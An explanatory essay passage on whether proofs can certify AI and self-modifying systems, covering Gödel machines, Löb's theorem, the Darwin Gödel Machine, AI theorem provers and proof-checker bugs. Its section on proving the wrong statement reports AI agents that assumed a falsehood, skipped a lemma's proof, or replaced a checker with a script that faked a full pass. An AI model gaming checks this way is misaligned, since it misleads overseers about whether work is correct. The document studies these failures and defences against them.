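Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies for proving bounds on the average accuracy of 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds. This is encouraging for Tegmark and Omohundro's hope of using mechanistic interpretability in proofs. The main obstacle was that the weights contain small irregularities with no apparent structure. A short proof has to assume the worst about each of them, and together these assumptions can make the bound too weak to be useful. A bound on average accuracy is also a weak safety guarantee, since the errors may all fall on the inputs that matter most.

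Some researchers would rather translate the model into something easier to analyse. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes using known correspondences to translate transformers into automata, which exact algorithms can analyse. But the resulting automaton may be far too large. If an automaton accepts at least one text, it accepts one with fewer tokens than the automaton has states. The transformers that Bergsträßer and colleagues built accept no text shorter than 2^(2ⁿ) tokens, so an equivalent automaton would need more than 2^(2ⁿ) states.

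Verifying a language model's answers to a single prompt is easier. A program can run the model on each partial answer and get the exact probability of every possible next token. Suppose the program has explored answers with a combined probability of 91%, including rule-breaking answers with a combined probability of 1%. The model's probability of breaking the rule is then between 1% and 10%, because the unexplored answers account for the other 9%. Exploring more answers narrows the range. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a deterministic verifier for language models, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also concerns limits on such probabilities. A limit for one prompt doesn't carry over to the next, and someone still has to write a program that recognises a bad answer.

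Current models are much larger than these networks. The leading companies don't publish the sizes of their best models, but Moonshot's Kimi K2, an open-weight model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 8,000 times as many as the version of GPT-2 above, and 13 million times as many as the vision transformers on which the best-established tool still fails in more than a third of cases. The GPT-2 certificates also cover only one token at a time, for inputs close to a given one, while an agent may write many thousands of tokens in response to text that nobody anticipated.

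## Can a proof still hold after a system learns or rewrites itself?

A proof about a neural network applies to the weights in its description D. Further training changes the weights. The proof is still valid for D, but D no longer describes the system. For example, the pump network that turns a pain score x into the rate r = ReLU(x) − w × ReLU(x − 5) never exceeds 5 ml an hour when w = 1, but it can after a training step lowers w to 0.9.

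One response is to prove the property again after every update and keep the new version switched off until the proof is finished. This works if updates are rare. If a proof takes 100 seconds and the system updates after each of 10,000 cases a day, the proofs for one day's updates take more than 11 days of computing.

Another approach is to prove something about the training procedure. When x is above 5, the pump's rate is 5 + (1 − w)(x − 5), which is at most 5 whenever w is at least 1. Suppose training changes only w, and a program resets w to 1 whenever an update lowers it below 1. Then "w is at least 1" is an invariant of training, and one short proof covers every network that training can produce. For a network with millions of weights, however, usually nobody knows such a simple safe region, and keeping the weights inside one may prevent useful learning.

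Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that statistical evidence also has a limited scope, since testing one trained network supports a claim only about that network. A claim about the training procedure needs results from many fresh training runs, and even then it covers the average result, not each network.

Developers can also put a fixed, proved component around the learner, such as the filter that replaces any dose above the pump's total limit with zero. The filter's proof doesn't depend on the weights, so retraining can't invalidate it. The proof does assume that the learner cannot alter the filter. That is easy to ensure for a network that only outputs a number, but harder for an agent that can edit files on its own computer. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), which concerns the software that runs a language model as an agent, recommends keeping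 evaluators, audit logs and permission limits strictly outside the part that changes.

### The Gödel machine

A program that can rewrite all of its own code could also rewrite its filter and its verifier. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the fullest design for such a program. The program may change any part of its software, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the change is useful.

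The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher and a list of axioms.

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each step changes the machine's memory | Unless the program jumps, the instruction pointer goes up by 1 |
| Rewards and costs | The value of inputs and the cost of actions | Total reward rises by 3 when two particular input bits are both 1 |
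| Environment | How inputs may depend on the machine's outputs | The surroundings follow some computable probability distribution |
| Uncertainty | Arithmetic, probability and statistics | The standard axioms of probability |
| Initial state | The machine's own starting code | Bits 7 to 9 start as 010 |
| Utility | The overall goal | Maximise expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life |

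The initial-state axioms serve as D, and the hardware and environment axioms belong to K. The machine's axioms can include its own code without circularity, because a program can print its own text.

The proof searcher tries short programs that build proofs. These programs can only fetch axioms, apply rules of inference, record observed contents of memory and do a few similar things, so they cannot add an incorrect step. The searcher gives each program a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If the fastest program for a proof has 20 instructions, each chosen from a set of 10, the search may take about 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in order of complexity because this factor does not grow with the difficulty of the proof.

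The searcher also writes a candidate replacement for the machine's code. Before running it, the machine must prove a *target theorem* of this form, for some time t:

utility if the machine switches at time t > utility if it does not switch at time t

If the machine doesn't switch, its current code keeps running and searching for other replacements. The theorem therefore compares the candidate with everything the machine might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, in the sense that making it is better than waiting for an alternative.

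Some target theorems are easy to prove. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine earns the most reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, but its initial program starts with a very long set-up phase that earns nothing. A short proof shows that it should skip the set-up and press the lever.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, either because the axioms are too weak or because the proof is too long for its memory and lifetime. In some environments it can never prove a target theorem. He argues that people can't do much about unprovable improvements either. This is unconvincing because engineers often adopt changes based on tests.

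The optimality theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, so if the environment axioms are false, the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistics, because they depend on assumed probabilities. This is a fair objection to proofs about the environment, but it does not apply to a proof that the new code never outputs a rate above 5.

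The target theorem is also about utility, not safety. A Gödel machine would delete its own safety filter if it could prove that doing so raised its expected reward. Its designers would therefore have to build the safety requirement into the utility function or require a separate proof that it holds.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A program that acts only on what it can prove faces a further difficulty when its replacement would do the same. The difficulty comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system T with enough arithmetic proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ. So, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can prove that its own proof of a statement would guarantee the statement's truth only if it can already prove the statement.

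Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true".
2. Add not-φ to T as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove φ.
3. If T does not prove φ, then adding not-φ to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged system can prove this too, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. Not-φ therefore contradicts T, which means that T proves φ.

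Suppose that program A takes an action only if T proves the action safe. A must decide whether to hand control to program B, which follows the same rule and uses the same logic but finds proofs faster.

1. A must prove in T that whatever B does will be safe.
2. A cannot work out in advance which actions B will take. It knows from B's code only that B takes an action b when T proves "b is safe".
3. To conclude that b is safe, A needs the statement "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe".
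4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this statement only if T already proves that b is safe. A would have to find a safety proof for each of B's possible actions itself, and for some of them there may be none.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, named this the *Löbian obstacle*. By this reasoning, A could not approve even an exact copy of itself. The obstacle is different from the problem that some safe changes cannot be proven safe, though the two are easy to confuse. In a forum discussion, *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, one contributor proposed requiring a proof for every change and accepting the loss of safe changes that have none. The reply was that work on the obstacle already starts from that rule and addresses a different problem.

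The obstacle seems to affect the Gödel machine too. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile. But a faster searcher is valuable because of the rewrites it will find, and the machine appears to have to assume that whatever its axioms prove is true in order to show that those rewrites will be good.

A can still approve B without relying on B's proofs. For example, if all of B's doses pass through the fixed filter, A can prove from the filter's code that B never gives an overdose. Several methods also weaken or avoid the obstacle itself, but each has a drawback.

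A program A can approve its successor B if A uses a stronger logic, with an added axiom that everything B's logic proves is true. B can then approve only a successor with an even weaker logic, so a program that starts ten levels up can approve a chain of at most ten successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless sequence of agents whose logic never falls below a fixed strength, but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

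*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests restricting the successor B to thinking, not acting. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean that it may not change some parts of its code. If B has to submit each proof to a fixed checker, nobody needs to trust B in general, because a checked proof that b is safe is itself a proof in T. The drawback is that B can never replace the checker or the part that acts with improved versions.

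*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow sentences that refer to themselves. Three common assumptions cause this, one of which is that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the problem. They change what counts as an agent's knowledge, but they can't change what T proves, because the corresponding assumptions about proof are theorems of arithmetic.

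*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve similar successors, but the paper sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. Relying on probabilities gives up the certainty that made proof attractive.

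Limits on memory and time don't remove the obstacle, since a version of Löb's theorem also holds for systems with bounded resources.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Nobody has built a Gödel machine that improves a modern AI system by proof. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a modification is an improvement, and notes that practical systems have replaced proof with statistical approximations.

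The best-known example is the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which tests each change on coding benchmarks instead of proving that it helps. Zhang, Hu and colleagues consider such a proof impossible in practice for most changes. For instance, a new testing tool sounds useful for a coding agent, but a tool designed for one setup may confuse an agent in another.

The system began with a single agent, which used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, it picked an agent from an archive. That agent examined records of its own performance, proposed a new feature and edited its own code. The language model's weights stayed fixed.

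The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which consists of real programming problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The improvement also held with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the improved one 59.5%. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

The system archives any new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if the change did not improve it, and is more likely to pick high-scoring agents for further changes. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate gains would have ended this lineage before it produced the best agent. A version without the archive did worse.

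These scores are also uncertain, because an agent with a true success rate of 50% will often score anywhere between 37% and 63% on a sample of 60 problems. A more serious problem for safety is that an agent can improve on a benchmark while getting worse at something the benchmark doesn't measure. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could then amplify the fault. They ran the agents in a sandbox and did not let them edit the procedure that selects and archives agents.

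Later systems changed how the search works. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agents to develop by the performance of their descendants rather than their own scores. Its developers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system can only estimate that value from a sample. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications.

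### Statistical tests for accepting a change

Some newer systems have stricter rules for keeping changes. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a language model edits the software that runs it, and the system keeps an edit only if performance does not drop on either the tasks used to devise it or a separate set. Success rates rose for all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

A system that tests many changes will sometimes accept a useless one by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of error, 40 independent tests of useless changes have an 87% chance of letting at least one through. Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine limits this risk over the system's whole life by dividing a total error budget δ among the tests. Test k may wrongly accept a change with probability at most δ/(k(k + 1)). With δ = 5%, that is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. These limits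 never add up to more than 5%, however many tests the system runs, so the probability that it ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%.

In one experiment, a program repeatedly adjusted the settings of a numerical method. When it accepted any change that looked better on eight test problems, 76.5% of 2,000 runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. With the error budget, no run accepted such a change, and final performance was 77.7% instead of 75.8%, but the program needed about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% test also made no errors and needed slightly fewer comparisons than the budget did, so the budget itself added no benefit in this experiment.

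Wu and colleagues also used the method to train an image classifier. The first proposed update raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points in a test on 25,000 randomly drawn images, and the system adopted it. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development, but a new test showed no gain, so the system kept the existing version.

As the error limit shrinks, small improvements become harder to detect. According to Wu and colleagues' formula, 370,000 comparisons are enough to give a one-point gain a 90% chance of passing the tenth test. They also proved that if the evidence from each test is limited in a certain way, the system will accept only finitely many changes in its lifetime.

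The guarantee covers an average score on a fixed set of conditions, so it doesn't limit rare disasters. It holds only if the system cannot rewrite the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much budget it has used. Wu and colleagues call this self-modification within a boundary. So the restriction that avoids the Löbian obstacle is needed even when no proof is required.

### Gumbau Mezquita's results on self-modification

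Gumbau Mezquita's paper on the unverifiability of advanced AI applies Trakhtenbrot's theorem to fixed systems and also covers systems that rewrite themselves. It describes self-modification as a computable rule that turns each version's code into the next version's code.

The broadest result concerns *bounded* checkers, which observe the system's behaviour on finitely many inputs at each stage and accept the system if all of that behaviour is correct. For every such checker, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a self-modifying system that passes at every stage even though every version is unsafe. Each version behaves correctly on the inputs the checker will test at that stage and incorrectly on all others.

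This is correct, but it assumes that there are infinitely many possible inputs, that the test inputs are predictable, and that the checker judges only by outputs. A few unpredictable random tests would quickly expose this system. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any checker that finishes can inspect only a limited part of a system's behaviour. Like Agarwal's similar argument, this does not apply to a verifier that reads the code.

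Another theorem concerns whether a program stays safe after its next rewrite. Suppose a rewriting rule makes some safe programs unsafe and leaves the safety of others unchanged. If the rule's effect depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rewrite will change its safety. This is Rice's theorem applied to the property "the rewrite doesn't change whether this program is safe".

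Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even when a program is known to be safe, no algorithm can tell whether its next version will be. The theorem does not imply this, and the paper's example contradicts it. In that example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the rewriting rule produces a program that answers only the input 0. The next version of every safe program is therefore unsafe, so an algorithm that always returns "unsafe" is always right. The conclusion holds for some other rules, such as one that produces a program that simulates an arbitrary machine and misbehaves if that machine halts.

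The pump network whose weight never falls below 1 can keep learning forever and provably stay within its limit. It is a counterexample to the paper's further claim that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem, though this limits self-improvement.

These theorems also do not apply to a system limited to provable changes. Suppose a fixed checker runs a new version only if it comes with a proof that it both satisfies S and cannot alter or bypass the checker. If the first version meets both conditions, then by induction every later version does too, provided the logic is sound and the premises are true. The checker never has to decide whether an arbitrary change is safe, because it can refuse any change that arrives without a proof. It also need not be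 a general AI system, because checking a proof takes far less ability than finding one. This answers Gumbau Mezquita's objection that anything able to supervise a general AI system must itself be a general, self-modifying AI system, which then needs its own supervisor.

Such a system will reject infinitely many safe changes, and may eventually find no more changes that it can prove safe. Each proof also relies on K, which may become false as the system gains abilities. If a later version of the pump's controller can send messages to nurses, a message might lead a nurse to give the patient the same drug by mouth. Premise K2, that the patient gets the drug from nowhere else, would then be false, and the patient could get an overdose even though every version of the controller had passed the checker.

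## Do AI theorem provers move the limits?

A system that adopts only proved changes needs a steady supply of proofs, and in 2026 AI systems became much better at finding them. A better search can find proofs that previously took too much work to find, but it can't prove what the premises don't entail. An AI prover is a program, so the undecidability theorems apply to it, and first-order entailment remains only semi-decidable.

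### A program that depended on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that it is equivalent to an elementary inequality. For a whole number n, let σ(n) be the sum of all the numbers that divide n, and let H be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis is true exactly when, for every n from 1 upward,

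σ(n) ≤ H + eᴴ ln H.

For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.3.

Suppose a program checks this inequality for one number after another and performs the forbidden action if it ever fails. Like the Goldbach program, it is safe exactly when a conjecture is true, in this case the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge found it by working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

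The program itself did not change in November. Its safety had always followed from the standard axioms of mathematics, but nobody had found the proof. (A formal certificate for the program would also need machine-checked proofs of Lagarias's result and of the program's code, which are much smaller tasks.)

Sutherland (2026) exported the proof as a file of about 62 gigabytes and published the results of checking it in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. One independent checker accepted the file after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another accepted it after just over three minutes on 64 threads.

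The theorem that no sound verifier can certify every safe program still holds. A verifier can now certify the Riemann program, but Pérez-Acle's construction uses the improved verifier to build another short, safe program that the verifier cannot certify. The construction would also work on a verifier that included the best AI prover anyone will ever build.

Better search also cannot help when every proof is too long to write down, as for some true statements of Presburger arithmetic.

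### Other mathematical results of 2026

On 6 October OpenAI released a large set of results from an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version that Lean can check. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to get even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. So here an AI system proved that a limit on computation is real. A day later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood the proof.

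The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also lists algorithms that reduce the computation needed to solve parity games and related games. They run in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Verification researchers use parity games to work out whether a controller can meet a requirement however its environment behaves. AI systems can therefore reduce the work of verification in two ways, by finding individual proofs and by finding faster general algorithms.

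*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists "Navier-Stokes forced blowup" among theorems that have formal proofs. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the theorem shows that they can produce infinite speeds under an outside force.

AI systems also translate known proofs into formal ones. *FLT* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, reports that an internal Anthropic model formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, following a 1995 account of the argument. The formal proof is 13 million lines long.

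### Proofs about distributed systems

A software proof is harder to set up than a proof of a known conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis, because somebody first has to describe the system and its requirements. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on software proofs in *TLAPS-Bench*, using 95 system descriptions written in TLA⁺, a language that engineers use for systems in which many processes or computers interact. Each description gives the starting states and the permitted steps. The agent receives a description and a property, and must either write a proof that a checker accepts or find a run that violates the property.

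One task concerns etcd, a database that runs on several servers. The servers elect a leader for each numbered term, and the property to prove is that no term ever has two leaders. Even if there is only one leader now, a second could be elected at the next step, so an agent needed a stronger invariant. It proved that every leader has votes from a majority of the servers, and that no server votes for two candidates in the same term. Any two majorities share at least one server, and that server voted only once, so two leaders in the same term must be the same server.

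The full collection has 265 properties. Cheng and colleagues retire the ones that agents find easy, and they tested four OpenAI models on 70 of the harder ones. They counted a property as proved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model, at maximum effort | Properties proved, out of 70 | Cost of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31 (44%) | $329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 (43%) | $1,086 |
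| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15 (21%) | $5,602 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 (10%) | $31 |

With less effort, Sol and Astra still proved 24 or 25 properties, while Terra and Luna proved none.

In 1,455 of the failed attempts, the agent left the proof incomplete, usually because it had not found a strong enough invariant. In another 537, it handed the whole property to an automatic solver without breaking it into smaller steps. Sol proved that etcd has at most one leader per term but did not prove that committed entries survive. No model proved the one property of Wildfire, a protocol that keeps processors' copies of memory consistent.

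A good idea sometimes mattered more than the amount of computation. Terra wrote about 13,000 lines of intermediate proofs about leadership in ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates other programs, and ran out of budget. Astra treated recorded votes and certain messages in transit alike, as claims of support for a leader, and then proved both leadership properties.

Agents also produced the first formal proofs for several databases' write-ahead logs, which let a database recover after a crash. Engineers had previously tested these designs only with model checkers, which covered limited cases.

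While preparing the benchmark, Cheng and colleagues found 46 problems in the specifications. In a specification of MongoDB, another database, a transaction could read through two routers with different timestamps and so get inconsistent data. Earlier model checking had missed this because it used only one router.

These are proofs about designs. They show that the database behaves correctly only if its code follows the design, which is a separate question.

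### Copying a programming language into Lean

AI agents are also starting to verify existing code. Python has no precise written definition, so in practice the language is whatever its main implementation, CPython, does. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes how agents running Opus 5.5 translated CPython's functions into Lean line by line. The agents tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A function counted as finished only after a second agent had reviewed the work.

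By 9 November the project had accepted 4,071 functions and finished 16% of CPython's checkable code. The Lean code had 613,318 lines, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas. The work also produced 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs can crash Python or corrupt memory when ordinary Python code runs.

This is a large advance on the years of expert labour that went into seL4, but the guarantee is weaker. The proofs are about the Lean copies, and only tests connect those copies to the C code that computers run. The proofs also rest on assumptions. For example, every proof about the function that counts the numbers in a range with a given step size assumes that the step is not zero, so the calling code has to ensure this. And because Python has no official definition, somebody has to decide whether a strange result is a bug.

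### Bugs in proof checkers

AI systems are also good at finding bugs in proof checkers. The Lean kernel bug of July 2026 became known after Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that you can start with any positive whole number and always reach 1 by repeatedly halving the number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd.

The disproof was false, but Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel dropped certain unused parts of a definition before checking them, so an invalid part could go undetected. The disproof also passed a week-old version of the independent checker nanoda, which wrongly accepted the expression that the kernel never inspected.

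*Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on the blog Machine Logic, questions whether second checkers are worth having. Its author knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda, a second checker, had caught all the further kernel bugs that Daniel Selsam found. A second checker therefore helps, though someone who knows the bugs in both checker and kernel can still get a false proof past them.

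A false proof can also look valid without any error in the kernel's logic. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows one that uses a bug in a Lean function for extracting part of a text. The bug affects Lean 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. But the communities' checkers used an exported copy of that proof, which contains no code that could interfere with them.

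A stronger defence is to prove that the checker is correct. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and verified under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The specification is that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. No model makes "False" true, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it if set theory is consistent.

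The proof does not cover the compiler and other software that con-leche needs to run. To reduce the risk from faults in that software, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a different programming language, and to help produce a second verified checker, con-ron. The same compiler fault is unlikely to affect both.

The work was done quickly. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* first explaining an earlier design to Claude on 30 July, and Lean included con-leche by 15 October. But a proof checker is unusually well suited to verification, because its specification is pure mathematics and needs no premises about people or physical surroundings.

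When the Riemann proof appeared, the versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict on it, the equivalent of "unknown", because it used a kind of definition they did not support. A newer version of con-leche accepted it.

### Proving the wrong statement

Even a flawless checker only establishes the formal statement it checks, and some agents have tried to change the statement or avoid the check. Cheng and colleagues show three cases from real runs:

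- An agent added a premise that amounts to assuming a falsehood, from which everything follows.
- An agent relied on a lemma and left out its proof.
- An agent replaced the checker with a script that printed a message that all 214 parts of the proof had passed.

To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues make the description and the property read-only, trace every lemma each proof depends on, and recheck each proof in a fresh environment. Breitner has not seen an agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. Adding a false premise takes much less skill than finding a kernel bug, so it is probably the more common danger.

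Making the property read-only helps only if the property is right. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible but wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. People would notice this error because they can't prove a false statement. An error that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous because the proof succeeds.

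Suppose an agent has to formalise the requirement that a patient never gets more than 20 mg, and writes "if the pump has run for more than two hours, the patient has had at most 20 mg". D2 limits the pump to two hours, so the condition is never met. The statement is *vacuous*, meaning it is true only because it never applies, and a verifier would prove it even for a fluid ten times too strong.

A proof may also cover less than readers expect. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

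Reading the statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a mistake in the list of groups would probably have made the theorem false. Safety specifications don't have this protection, because a definition of harm that leaves out half of all harms makes a system easier to prove safe.

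Some tools reduce how much people have to read. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean community put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. A reviewer could therefore skip the 17 million lines of proof and focus on one short definition, which experts had already vetted. No comparable definition exists for "this AI system does no harm".

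Reviewers can also test a specification by changing it. If a verifier can still prove the pump safe after someone lowers the limit from 20 mg to 0, the statement is probably vacuous. A prover can check whether a condition is ever met, as Álvez and colleagues did for ontologies, and a model checker can produce sample runs for an engineer to inspect. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) notes that people can try different versions of a statement more easily when proofs take less effort. But none of these tests can show whether the premises about the world are true.
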